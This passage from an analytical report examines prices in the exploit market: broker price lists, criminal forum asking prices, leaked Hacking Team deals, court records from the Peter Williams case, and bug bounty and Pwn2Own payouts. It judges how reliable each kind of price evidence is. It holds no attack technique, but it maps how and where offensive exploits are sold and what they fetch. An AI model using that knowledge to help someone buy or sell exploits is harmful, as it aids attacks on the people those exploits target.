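Bekrar's explanation for the Android price increase is a claim about production cost. He was in a good position to know, but he was also trying to recruit people who could supply Android exploits. CERT-EU suggests that the release of Android 10 in the same month also contributed to the increase. The release could have broken existing exploits and so raised prices without making Android permanently more expensive to attack.

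Other brokers' later prices did not keep this order. Operation Zero offered the same $20 million for either phone in 2023, and by 2024 Crowdfense was offering up to $2 million more for the iPhone. These brokers have different customers, so their prices do not prove that Zerodium's were wrong in 2019, but they make it hard to treat the ranking as a property of the phones. The reversal is decent evidence that Zerodium had plenty of iPhone exploits and too few Android ones in September 2019, but much weaker evidence that a competent team would have had to spend more to break into an Android phone than into an iPhone.

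### Why firewall exploits look cheap

A company's firewall and VPN appliance (the device through which staff connect from outside) are exposed to the internet and often give access to the whole internal network. Yet Crowdfense offers only $100,000 for remote code execution on a Cisco or Fortinet device, and 50 to 70 times as much for an iPhone exploit chain. TrendAI says that exploits for such devices are "significantly underpriced" for the access they give, and that state attackers like them because they can accept losing them.

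Much of the gap comes from comparing different products. The iPhone price is for several exploits that work together without a click, whereas the firewall price is for one step. The firewall price looks less unusual next to Crowdfense's other single-step entries. Remote code execution costs $250,000 on Exchange, $300,000 on Outlook and $500,000 on Apache, which is two and a half to five times the firewall price. Windows privilege escalation has the same price as the firewall exploit.

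Low demand probably does not explain the rest of the gap, at least across the whole market. TrendAI counted four major campaigns within 18 months against Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN product with only about 33,000 installations worldwide. Crowdfense's customers may still care less about firewalls. A police force that wants to read one suspect's messages needs that person's phone, and access to a company's network may not help.

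Attackers also have a cheap substitute in n-days, flaws that already have a fix. Ivanti fixed one serious flaw in February 2025, and TrendAI dates the start of one group's attacks to mid-March, three or four weeks after the fix. If many owners are slow to update, a buyer has less reason to pay $100,000 for a flaw that nobody knows about. This would hold down the price of a zero-day even if it were hard to find.

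Exploits for firewalls and similar devices may also be in plentiful supply, possibly because the products are weak enough for many researchers to find flaws in them. If so, competition would keep prices close to the cost of the work, which would explain a low price for valuable access. Nvwa's old list also priced these exploits well below those for computers and phones, so the pattern is not unique to Crowdfense.

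TrendAI supports its view by comparing broker prices with the prizes at its own hacking contest, Pwn2Own. Brokers offer 20 to 40 times the prize for phones, but TrendAI calculates that they offer only two to five times the prize for home routers. However, the lowest router prize in its figures is $3,000, and Crowdfense's price is $50,000, almost 17 times as much. The comparison also excludes company firewalls, because the contest did not cover them.

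The prices are also suspiciously uniform. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for exploits against products from each of seven makers, namely Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix, SonicWall, MikroTik, Huawei and Sophos. These products are very unlikely to be equally hard to attack, so Crowdfense probably set one price for the whole category. If so, the Fortinet price gives no information about Fortinet in particular. Crowdfense lists no price for some other products, including those from Ivanti and F5. The list would not help a buyer choose between two firewalls. It does give some reason to think that firewall exploits in general are easier to obtain than complete phone exploit chains, though the run of attacks on Ivanti devices is stronger evidence for that.

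### Advertisements and old quotations

A broker gains from posting a high price on its website even if it never pays that much. The price attracts news coverage, which brings in researchers who might not otherwise know the firm exists and who may then accept less. When Zerodium announced its first $1 million prize, Fortune could not say whether it was a publicity stunt. Crowdfense sent its launch offer to journalists, which Vice thought unusual in such a secretive industry.

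Operation Zero's $20 million offer gives the most reason for doubt, because phones did not become a hundred times harder to break into in the week when the price rose a hundredfold. CPO Magazine considered the simplest theory to be that the firm did not intend to pay anywhere near the maximum. Sergey Zelenyuk, the firm's chief executive, said instead that the offers might be temporary and that prices depended heavily on what was available on the market. He told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted by Cyber Security News, that a government that needs a phone exploit will sometimes pay "as much as possible" to get it before anyone else does. By his account, the price reflected urgency and scarcity as well as difficulty. Some of it may also be compensation for legal risk, because a researcher in a NATO country could get into serious trouble for selling to a Russian firm that supplies only non-NATO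 buyers.

The researcher who distrusted Advanced Security Solutions still thought that advertised prices were normally "in the ball park", and he called $20 million low for a seller without scruples. He gave no figures for completed deals, but his view is a reason not to dismiss the lists as pure publicity.

The brokers' budgets limit how often they could pay their top prices. Crowdfense's $30 million would buy four iPhone chains at $7 million each, leaving $2 million for everything else. PrivacyTools reports that Zerodium was spending between $1 million and $3 million a month in total. Even in a $3 million month, one $2.5 million Android chain would have used most of the money. Both firms could have paid the maximum occasionally, but most of their purchases must have been much cheaper.

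Old lists can also understate what brokers pay. Zelenyuk said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed and had not updated them. He had an interest in making his own offer look less extravagant, but the dates support his claim. Zerodium's $2.5 million price for Android dated from September 2019 and was still its public maximum in 2023, by which time US consumer prices had risen by about a fifth. Crowdfense more than doubled its maximum the year after Zelenyuk spoke, although a single revision does not show what it had been paying before. The phone prices that observers found on Crowdfense's site in 2026 were also two years old.

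A list price may therefore be higher than the broker usually pays, because it is a maximum meant to attract attention, or lower than the broker would pay today, because nobody has revised it. A current Crowdfense price is still a reasonable rough indication of scale, so $500,000 for a hypervisor escape suggests hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than thousands or tens of millions. Such a price is too imprecise to show that one product is 10% more secure than another. Operation Zero's $20 million is not even a rough indication without evidence that someone received it.

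### Asking prices on criminal forums

Prices on criminal forums are what sellers ask, while brokers' lists give what a buyer is willing to pay, so the two kinds of figures do not belong in one series. The goods also differ, because many forum sellers offer exploits for flaws that are already public and will sell the same code to several customers.

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) was the first detailed study of these prices. Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity to get into a Russian forum, then examined its advertisements from July 2010 to April 2017. After excluding sellers whom the forum had banned or reported as cheats, he had 89 exploits in 38 packages. Packages sold outright had a median price of $3,000 and a maximum of $8,000, and most contained a single exploit. Customers could also rent an exploit kit, a web server loaded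 with several exploits, for a median of $400.

These exploits were n-days. Allodi identified them by the flaws' public reference numbers, which a zero-day does not yet have, and he left zero-days out of the study. Zero-days were rarely traded on the forum. In a preliminary sample of 19 advertisements, one offered a zero-day, and it attracted 44 replies but no sign of a sale.

Zero-days are now a much larger part of what forum sellers claim to have. Pavlovskaia and Belousov, of the security company Kaspersky, collected 414 advertisements to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and May 2024. About half concerned zero-days or newly disclosed flaws. Sellers typically wanted $60,000 to $250,000 for a zero-day that gave full rights on Windows, and $500 to $10,000 if the flaw had recently become public. The lower range is close to the prices Allodi found years earlier. Most of the thirtyfold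 difference between his $8,000 maximum and the $250,000 comes from comparing n-days with zero-days.

Kaspersky (2024) ran a longer count, ending in September 2024, and found 547 advertisements and an average price of $100,000 for remote code execution exploits. Its period overlaps with Pavlovskaia and Belousov's, so the two studies are not independent. Demand for older exploits has also lasted. TrendAI saw the underground trade shrinking in 2021, but in data from January 2023 to January 2026 it found a revived market with steady interest in n-days.

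The Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied zero-day advertisements from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* that Microsoft products accounted for 32% of them, the website software WordPress for 15%, and Fortinet and Linux for 7% each. Almost all the WordPress offers were for flaws in add-ons by other developers, and only one was for a flaw in WordPress itself. This matters when comparing them with Crowdfense's $500,000 WordPress entry, because a flaw in one add-on affects only the sites that use it. Some deals closed in less than six hours, which suggests that at least some of the advertised zero-days find buyers.

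Nobody outside the deal can easily tell which part. A seller cannot prove that an exploit works without revealing much about it, and a buyer who pays first may get nothing. Forums address this with escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has received the goods. Pavlovskaia and Belousov found that most sellers insisted on escrow. They also found incomplete exploits, old flaws that sellers passed off as new, and offers of exploits that did not exist. Of the sellers, 57% had made only one offer, so most had little reputation to lose.

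According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the vulnerabilities in the advertisements BI.ZONE studied never received a public description. This could be because the sellers had real zero-days and the buyers kept them secret, or because the flaws were invented. Sellers said in only a quarter of the advertisements that their exploit worked on current versions of the software. A genuine zero-day normally should, although other sellers may have left this out.

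Comparing asking prices with Crowdfense's list can help identify doubtful offers. The range for Windows privilege escalation, $60,000 to $250,000, includes Crowdfense's $100,000, so those offers are at least plausible. In May 2024 a seller asked $1.8 million for an Outlook zero-day, six times Crowdfense's price, and security experts and forum members questioned whether it was worth that much. An extremely low price is suspicious too. CybersecAsia's *US$125k critical Windows zero-day RCE exploit for sale* (2025) describes an exploit that supposedly took over fully updated Windows machines remotely, without any user action. Crowdfense advertises $1 million for a zero-click Windows chain. The seller may have had nothing to sell, may have been someone Crowdfense would not deal with, or may have planned to sell to several customers, since eight sales at $125,000 would have brought in the same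 $1 million.

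## Checking advertised prices against actual sales

Leaks, a prosecution, press reports and one seller's own account have revealed the prices agreed in a handful of exploit sales. These figures provide a rough check on the prices brokers advertise, and they show how much of what the final buyer pays goes to the person who found the flaw.

### Ranking the evidence

Court records are the best evidence of a price. Investigators can obtain contracts and payment receipts, and a defendant who pleads guilty has to admit to the facts. Leaked contracts and emails come next, because people wrote them to do business rather than for publicity. An email may, however, mention a price that was discussed but never paid. Officials who disclose their own government's spending know the amount, but they usually give a total for a whole system or for several years. Press reports with named sources rank lower,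 since the reporter depends on what those people remember and choose to tell. A seller's account published under his own name is about as reliable and usually more detailed. Advertised offers come last because a broker can make one without buying anything.

Second-hand lists can easily confuse offers with sales. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents helped to compile, is useful for finding documents and includes a warning against treating offers as sales. Yet its table of confirmed sales includes a $95,000 Windows exploit that Hacking Team, an Italian maker of surveillance software, apparently never bought. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, examined the company's leaked emails and found that correspondence about the exploit tailed off before testing began. The sale was supposed to be exclusive, but the broker's later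 updates still listed the exploit as available.

The table gives the sales for which a price is public and the evidence is reasonably good.

| Date | Product | Evidence | Agreed price | Payment terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Exploit for a Linux server program | Seller's account | $50,000 | One payment |
| October 2013 | Flash exploit, non-exclusive | Leaked emails | $45,000 | $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000, monthly |
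| January 2014 | Flash exploit, non-exclusive | Leaked emails | $40,000 | $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000, monthly |
| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader exploit | Leaked emails | $80,500 | Instalments, under the broker's contract |
| April 2015 | Flash exploit, non-exclusive | Leaked emails | $39,000 | 60%, 20% and 20%, monthly |
| 2016 | Method of unlocking an iPhone | Press report | $900,000 | Not public |
| April 2022 | Stolen tool, "Item 1" | Court record | $240,000 | More to follow for updates |
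| December 2023 | Stolen tool, "Item 2" | Court record | $2 million | Part up front, the rest over time |
| June 2025 | Stolen tool, "Item 8" | Court record | $500,000 | $300,000, then two payments of $100,000 |

### Charlie Miller's Linux exploit

Charlie Miller worked for the US National Security Agency for five years before becoming an independent researcher. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, describes finding a flaw in a common Linux server program one evening in the summer of 2005. Greenberg (2007), in *Now you can SELL security flaw*, identified the program as Samba. Miller submitted his work to the agency for review in November 2005 and did not get permission to release it until July 2006.

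A friend whose company had government contacts then offered the exploit to several agencies in return for 10% of the sale. One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he thought he should have asked for more. However, the buyer required the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. Miller handed over the code so the buyer could try to adapt it.

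Two weeks later the buyer had the exploit but still had not decided, and Miller had not been paid. He posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the code on a public mailing list so that he could later prove he had it on that date. Three days later he accepted $50,000, to be paid whether or not the exploit worked on the version the buyer wanted. If his friend's 10% came out of that sum, Miller kept $45,000.

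The same code attracted offers of $10,000 and $80,000 within weeks and sold for a price between the two. Miller had no price list to consult and thought he might have missed the fair price by a factor of ten or more.

His next attempt, in January 2007, brought in nothing. He was helping an acquaintance sell an exploit for Microsoft PowerPoint, which Miller guessed might be worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. Offers started at $5,000, and he had settled on $12,000 with a security company when he learned that Microsoft had fixed the flaw, 24 days after its discovery.

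Failed sales rarely appear in collections of prices. If a developer sells one exploit for $50,000 but can't sell another of equal difficulty because the bug is fixed first, the average income is $25,000 per exploit. Tsyrklevich notes that brokers fail to sell many of the exploits they offer.

### The Hacking Team emails

In 2015 someone broke into Hacking Team and published its email archive. Tsyrklevich used the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with exploit sellers, including Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer. Toropov sold Hacking Team three exploits for Adobe's Flash browser add-on at $39,000 to $45,000 each.

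Hacking Team had three days to test the first exploit. It agreed to pay in three monthly instalments and could stop paying if Adobe fixed the flaw before the last payment. The broker Netragard's contract with Hacking Team's US representative had similar terms. It split any price above $40,000 into payments of 50%, 25% and 25%, and reduced the total if a fix came early.

Such terms make the agreed price somewhat higher than what the seller can expect to receive. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $100,000 on Netragard's schedule, with the instalments a month apart, and the chance of a fix is 10% in each month. The seller's expected income is

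$50,000 + (0.9 × $25,000) + (0.81 × $25,000) = $92,750.

If the flaw has a 30% chance of being fixed each month, expected income falls to $79,750. The correction is fairly small unless the flaw is very likely to be discovered soon.

In April 2015, Toropov sold Hacking Team an exploit for $39,000. Adobe fixed the flaw within a month, and Toropov supplied a replacement for free. Hacking Team got two exploits for that price, although the first was useful only briefly. Anyone who saw only the invoice would not know that the price included a replacement if the flaw was fixed.

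Exclusivity made a much larger difference. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exploit he promised not to sell to anyone else, so the $45,000 exploit would have cost around $135,000. Tsyrklevich concludes that Toropov probably resold his non-exclusive exploits often. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, asked $105,000 for exclusive rights to a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive rights, a difference of only 25%. An analyst comparing a non-exclusive sale with an exclusive offer therefore has to multiply the sale price by a factor between 1.25 and 3, with little basis for choosing which.

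Sellers also lowered their prices in negotiation. Netragard asked $100,000 for the Adobe Reader exploit and accepted $80,500. Part of that reduction may reflect a smaller purchase, because Hacking Team seems to have taken the exploit without the component that escaped Reader's sandbox. During testing, Hacking Team found that the exploit did not work on the 64-bit version of Windows 8.1. The specification had not included that version, and the developer wanted another $30,000 to support it, which would have raised the price by 37%.

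Hacking Team was not a typical buyer. Many suppliers would sell only to governments, so it dealt mostly with small sellers or bought leftovers from larger ones. The exploit firm VUPEN told Hacking Team that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and were not worth selling to Hacking Team's customers for $50,000. COSEINC, a Singapore company, asked the equivalent of $360,000 for one Internet Explorer component, which Tsyrklevich considers exorbitant. Hacking Team also appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit. Its purchases are good evidence of what a second-rank buyer paid, but a government with better contacts may have bought different goods.

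The emails contain no iPhone sale to compare with the brokers' highest offers. Netragard's head, Adriel Desautels, told Hacking Team that exclusive rights to an iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million, and that he thought such exploits were overpriced. His private estimate makes Zerodium's $1 million prize of 2015 seem more credible, though neither figure proves that anyone paid that much.

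### The FBI's iPhone purchase

In 2016 the FBI used a purchased tool to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to Syed Rizwan Farook, who carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, published on journalist Kim Zetter's site Zero Day, names the supplier as Azimuth Security, an Australian firm. The FBI paid $900,000 for the tool, according to an April 2021 Washington Post report cited in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. A news report is weaker evidence of the price than a contract or an invoice.

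The figure lies between Zerodium's regular iPhone price of about $500,000 and the $1.5 million it offered later in 2016, but it was for a different product. Zerodium wanted exploits that could take control of a phone remotely, while the FBI already had the phone and needed to get past its passcode. The payment shows that a government would pay about $1 million for an iPhone exploit it badly wanted, but not that Zerodium's prices were accurate.

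The sale shows that the FBI, or another customer Azimuth would serve, had to spend no more than $900,000 to open that phone. The cost per phone depends on how often a buyer can use the method. If it opened 100 phones of that kind, the cost would come to $9,000 each.

### Peter Williams's contracts

Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, the L3Harris division from which Peter Williams stole the tools he sold to Operation Zero. His prosecution produced the only exploit prices here that come from court records. Prosecutors called the tools Items 1 to 8 and never disclosed which products the tools attacked.

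Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports the contract terms from a statement of facts that accompanied Williams's guilty plea. Williams signed a separate contract for each tool under the name John Taylor. Operation Zero promised an initial payment once it had checked that the code worked, and further payments if the code kept working. In one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

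The April 2022 contract for Item 1 was for about $240,000, with extra payments for updates. The contract for Item 2, in December 2023, was for $2 million, and the one for Item 8, in June 2025, was for $500,000. Promised payments under all eight contracts totaled more than $4 million. Subtracting the $2.74 million for Items 1, 2 and 8 leaves at least $1.26 million for the other five tools and any support, or about $250,000 per tool, which is close to the price of Item 1.

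Williams received far less than the contracts promised. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, which Insurance Journal (2025) described as equal to his alleged profits. The true amount could be higher, since Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the court documents mention initial payments of more than $1.3 million and give no overall total.

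His arrest explains only part of the shortfall. When the FBI confronted him in August 2025, he was still waiting for the rest of the money for Item 8, which was at most $200,000. If he received about $1.3 million in total, Operation Zero cannot have paid the full $2 million for Item 2 either, although it had signed that contract twenty months earlier. He had received $300,000 for Item 8 and $240,000 for Item 1, which would leave about $760,000 for the other six tools, including Item 2. The broker may have spread its payments over years. Some payments may also have depended on the tools continuing to work, and some of the tools may have stopped working.

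### Why an average of $162,500 misleads

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* divides $1.3 million by eight to get $162,500 per tool, less than a hundredth of the $20 million that Operation Zero advertised in 2023. It calls this gap the most important data point in modern pricing analysis, but the two figures measure different things.

The $20 million was a maximum for a complete phone chain, and nobody outside the case knows whether any of the eight tools attacked a phone. The Justice Department calls them "cyber-exploit components", and Trenchant sold both complete tools and separate parts, so some of the eight may have performed only a single step and would have cost less than a full chain.

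The average also uses the amounts Williams received, whereas an advertised price is a promised amount. The promised amounts average at least $500,000, three times as much. That average is not very informative either, because Item 2 accounts for up to half of the total.

Williams's circumstances were also unusual, because he had no development costs to recover and could not offer Trenchant's tools openly to several buyers without risking discovery. His lawyer said he chose the tools he thought least likely to cause harm, and those may have been less valuable. But prosecutors said he chose Operation Zero because it paid the most on the open market. He had a good salary and could afford to refuse a poor offer, so there is no strong reason to think he sold for very little.

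Comparing the contracts one at a time is more useful. Zero Day quotes the statement of facts, which describes the $2 million price for Item 2 as "consistent with a public bug bounty" from September 2023, when Operation Zero raised its phone prices. The wording suggests that the broker paid, or at least promised, roughly what it advertised for that kind of tool.

The contract for Item 1, a tool of unknown type, was for $240,000. It dates from before the increase, when the broker's maximum was still $200,000, so the price was at least not below the broker's usual range. After the maximum rose a hundredfold, the largest known contract, for a different tool, was worth about eight times as much as the first, and the last contract was worth only twice as much as the first.

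Operation Zero signed one of these contracts for $2 million, so its offers were probably not just publicity. But the contracts don't support the $20 million figure. The highest contract price made public is a tenth of that, and Williams probably did not receive all of it.

### From the finder to the final user

Brokers' price lists mostly show what a finder can earn. A government that buys through intermediaries pays more, so anyone estimating attack cost has to specify which price they are using.

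A simple commission adds little to what the buyer pays. Miller's friend took 10%. The *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* compilation also includes statements from two brokers. One charged 15% on sales to governments and 17% on sales to companies, and the other charged about 15%. If a government pays $100,000 and the broker keeps 15%, the finder gets $85,000, so the government pays about 1.18 times what the finder earns.

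A former US official gave DeSombre Bernsen a much more extreme example, in which an exploit that starts at $100,000 costs the government $750,000 to $1 million. Commissions of 15% cannot plausibly explain this increase, because it would take thirteen brokers in a row to turn $100,000 into $750,000. Most of the increase must come from firms that buy an exploit and resell it at a price of their own. Some of these firms do real work on the exploit, such as testing it, adapting it to the customer's systems and supporting it. DeSombre Bernsen nevertheless found that intermediaries with government connections drive up costs and make the market less efficient in the United States and its closest intelligence allies. The US buying process also favours large contractors, which makes it harder for small suppliers to sell without an intermediary.

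One firm told RAND researchers that its prices were three to five times Zerodium's. If it meant the prices it charged customers, a tool for which Zerodium would pay a finder $500,000 would cost the firm's customers $1.5 million to $2.5 million. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from a single firm describing its own prices, and that firm had an interest in presenting its products as better than Zerodium's.

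Buyers can sometimes avoid the mark-up. Hacking Team believed that firms such as VUPEN bought most of their exploits and passed on the cost, so in April 2014 it went to a security conference in Singapore to recruit researchers directly. It hired one of them, Eugene Ching, for about $60,000 a year. In April 2015, about eight months into his contract, he delivered a Windows privilege escalation exploit and received a bonus of about $20,000. By then Hacking Team had paid him $80,000 or less in total, compared with the $95,000 it had negotiated for the broker's Windows exploit that it apparently never bought. The saving was modest, but Hacking Team could also direct what Ching worked on next.

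A well-connected state can do the same on a larger scale. For such an attacker, the $100,000 paid to the finder is a better guide to cost than the $1 million that another government pays through a chain of contractors. The $1 million figure is relevant to an attacker who has money but no direct access to finders.

### What theft and resale do to an estimate

Williams told the FBI that Items 1 and 3 were worth about $35 million to Trenchant. Operation Zero had promised $240,000 for Item 1, and the contract for Item 3 cannot have been for much more than $1.26 million, the amount left after the three known contracts. Trenchant's possible loss on the two tools was therefore more than twenty times what Williams stood to gain from selling them.

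The $35 million figure probably overstates the tools' value. It started as Williams's own estimate and seems to represent revenue that Trenchant might have earned from several governments. Zero Day reported that the court eventually ordered Williams to pay $10 million in restitution for the whole theft, in addition to the earlier $1.3 million. Even $10 million is about two and a half times the total that Operation Zero had promised him, so the price of a stolen exploit can be far below what an honest seller would want for it.

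Buyers can also resell stolen tools. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, yet he sold the Russian firm at least one more tool. The price the South Korean broker paid is unknown. Each resale gives another attacker an exploit without adding to the cost of developing it.

After a leak, attackers can get an exploit for free. Hacking Team paid $40,000 for one of the Flash flaws it bought from Toropov, and Adobe still didn't know about the flaw when Hacking Team's files appeared online in July 2015. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reported that criminals had added an exploit for it to several exploit kits before Adobe released a fix. One of the kits was spreading ransomware. Grooten (2019), in *VB2018 paper*, also mentions a group called Callisto among the attackers who used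 the leak.

The possibility of a cheap copy changes what a price can say about a system's security. Suppose an exploit costs $1 million from its maker, and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding a stolen or resold copy for $50,000. The average cost to an attacker who can afford either is

(0.7 × $1,000,000) + (0.3 × $50,000) = $715,000.

This average understates the problem. An attacker with $50,000 could not pay the maker's price but can still get the exploit 30% of the time. In those cases, a company that assumed its software was safe from anyone with less than $1 million would be wrong about that attacker.

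Public records give no way to estimate the real probability, because the owner of a stolen exploit may not know about the theft. Trenchant found out when the FBI alerted it in October 2024, two and a half years after Williams agreed to his first sale.

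## Reading bug bounties and contest prizes

Software makers and contest organisers publish much more about what they pay than brokers do. Apple and Google alone have paid researchers more than $116 million for reporting flaws. Like brokers, they advertise maximum payouts, but they also publish yearly totals, and contests announce each payment. Outsiders can therefore see which prizes people actually win.

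### How makers set and pay a bounty

A maker normally lists the kinds of flaw it will pay for, with a maximum for each. A finder sends a report, and the maker's staff reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is before the maker decides how much to pay. Some programmes have no list. TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws in many companies' products and passes them to the makers. It bases each payment on how widely people use the product, how serious the flaw is, whether the default settings expose it and whether an attacker would have to trick somebody.

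Apple announced a more mechanical bounty system in October 2025. Apple builds "Target Flags" into its operating systems, and a researcher who captures one proves a particular degree of control, such as the ability to run code. Each flag has a set award, which Apple pays once it has verified the capture, without waiting for a fix. It pays much less for separate components than for a complete exploit chain. Apple's top awards are therefore unusually similar to a broker's purchase, since both are for a finished chain that works on current phones.

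Bounties are usually lower than broker prices, partly because brokers pay extra for secrecy. Most bounty programs also require only a report, which is legal to sell and brings the finder public credit. The finder doesn't have to keep an exploit working for months to collect the last instalment, as someone selling to a broker might.

A maker that doubles a reward also pays twice as much to people who would have reported flaws for the old amount, which is the expense Ozment saw in Schechter's scheme. A broker can instead negotiate with one seller at a time.

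### Maximum, typical award and total spending

Apple's changes, which took effect in November 2025, doubled the top award to $2 million, for a zero-click chain comparable to commercial spyware. The maximum for a one-click chain rose from $250,000 to $1 million, and the maximum for an attack on a locked phone in the attacker's hands rose from $250,000 to $500,000. Apple also pays bonuses, which can bring the total above $5 million, for flaws in test versions of its software and for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts the phone to protect people at high risk.

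Past payments were much smaller. Between 2020 and October 2025 Apple paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, an average of roughly $44,000 each. Several reports earned $500,000, so most researchers must have received less than the average. Apple mentioned no award above $500,000, although it had been offering up to $1 million for a zero-click chain. A single $2 million award would equal about four months of the programme's average spending.

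Nobody had ever won a bounty in two of Apple's categories. One was for completely bypassing Gatekeeper, which checks applications on a Mac, without any action by the user. Apple had included Gatekeeper in the programme since 2020 and now offers $100,000 for such a bypass. The other was for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for which it now offers $1 million. The lack of a Gatekeeper winner is weak evidence that a bypass is costly to find, because criminals can often persuade a Mac's owner to override Gatekeeper's warning and so have little reason to look for a method that needs no user action.

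Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports over $17 million in rewards for 2025, a record and more than 40% above 2024. More than 700 researchers shared the money, so the average was at most about $24,000. According to VPNCentral's *Google paid a record $17.1 million for bug reports in 2025*, the top researcher on Google's leaderboard earned $811,000, which is over thirty times that average.

MediaPost reported that Google's largest single reward in 2024 was $110,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid $250,000 in 2025 to researchers who demonstrated a full exploit chain that escaped Chrome's sandbox. Chrome rewards totaled about $3.7 million that year, so one award of that size was almost 7% of the total. Rewards for Android and Google's own devices came to another $2.9 million.

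Even the average award depends on how one calculates it. In Google's cloud programme, 143 researchers earned $3,574,399 in 2025, or about $25,000 each. The average across the 1,774 cloud reports Google processed that year was only about $2,000, since many reports earn nothing. At one invitation-only event for cloud products in June, Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or $12,300 each. None of these averages is the price of a serious flaw in Google's cloud.

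The 40% increase is also hard to interpret. Suppose a maker pays $12,000 each for 1,000 flaws in one year and spends 40% more the next. It may have bought 1,400 flaws at the same price, perhaps because flaws became easier to find, or another 1,000 at $16,800 each, perhaps because they became harder to find. Google's total also rose in the first full year of its cloud programme, and a new programme adds to spending even if no product has changed.

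### Contest prizes as a test on a known date

Pwn2Own gives clearer evidence about individual products. The organisers announce the prizes in advance, entrants attack fully updated products, and the result is public the same day. The makers are told about the flaws the winners used and have 90 days to prepare fixes.

Entrants develop their exploits before the contest, so an attempt on stage takes only minutes. In October 2026 a researcher took over a Sonos speaker in less than a minute, according to Pixel Magazine's *Galaxy S26 volta a cair no Pwn2Own com três novos ataques* (2026). This shows that the exploit was ready and reliable, but not how long it took to make. A failure usually means that the exploit didn't work within the time allowed, and the same team might have succeeded with another hour.

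Payments also shrink as more people succeed. At the Berlin contest in May 2026, five entrants gained full rights on Windows 11. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists the first three payments as $30,000, $15,000 and $15,000, and the last two were $7,500 each. The payments fell because the contest pays the full prize only for the first success, not because Windows became easier to attack. A random draw decides who goes first. The $30,000 is therefore the figure to compare with other prices, and the number of winners is some evidence of how many people could do the work.

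Only one attack on a browser succeeded in Berlin. Orange Tsai, of the security firm DEVCORE, combined four flaws to escape Microsoft Edge's sandbox and won $175,000. Three entries against Firefox and two against Safari failed or were withdrawn, although they attempted only the first step, running code inside the browser. Timing may have been the cause. Mozilla had fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April, according to figures cited by Pesoli and colleagues, and any of those fixes could have broken an exploit prepared for May.

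On the last day, Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs SG escaped from VMware's ESXi hypervisor with a single flaw. Childs reported that the $200,000 payment included a bonus for running code in another customer's virtual machine. A second entrant's ESXi exploit did not work in time. Google's separate programme, kvmCTF, covers KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and offered $250,000 for a complete escape when it launched in 2024. A contest organiser and a software maker therefore chose similar amounts for similar results.

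Phones were the main attraction at Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026, which had a record number of phone entries, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). Contestants won $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, reports that the Japanese team Ikotas Labs earned $300,000 for taking over a Google Pixel 10 and another team, Xint, earned $150,000 for the same phone. A third team won $112,500.

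Those three payments average $187,500. Suppose a team had foreseen that three working exploits would turn up, thought itself equally likely to receive any of the payments, and gave itself a 50% chance of finishing an exploit in time. Its expected income would have been

0.5 × $187,500 = $93,750,

or less than a third of the advertised prize. A team that entered only for the money would not knowingly have spent more than that. Some teams also want the publicity, and they might have spent more.

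The organisers also offered up to $300,000 for an iPhone 17, but no team registered (Antipov, 2026, *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн*). Apple offers up to $1 million for a one-click exploit chain and up to $2 million for one that needs no click, so someone with a suitable exploit could legally earn several times as much by reporting it to Apple. The lack of entries therefore doesn't show that the iPhone costs more to break than the Pixel.

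### Contest prizes and broker prices

TrendAI concluded that brokers pay 20 to 40 times as much as Pwn2Own for a phone exploit. It compared contest prizes of $150,000 to $250,000, from 2023 and 2024, with Crowdfense's price of $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit.

However, the contest prizes and Crowdfense's prices are for different products. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, says entrants must attack a phone through its browser or over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth. Crowdfense's top price is for an attack that works from any distance without a click. Its price for a one-click chain through the browser is a closer match, and using it narrows the gap with the 2026 prize to about 7 to 12 times.

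The table compares the highest 2026 contest prizes, and some bounties, with Crowdfense's prices for the most similar exploits.

| Product and result | Bounty or prize | Crowdfense | Crowdfense's price compared with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $2 million (Apple) | $5–7 million | 2.5 to 3.5 times |
| iPhone, one-click chain | $1 million (Apple) | $2.5–3.5 million | 2.5 to 3.5 times |
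| iPhone, contest attack | $300,000 (no entry) | $2.5–3.5 million | 8 to 12 times |
| Pixel, contest attack | $300,000 (won) | $2–3 million | 7 to 10 times |
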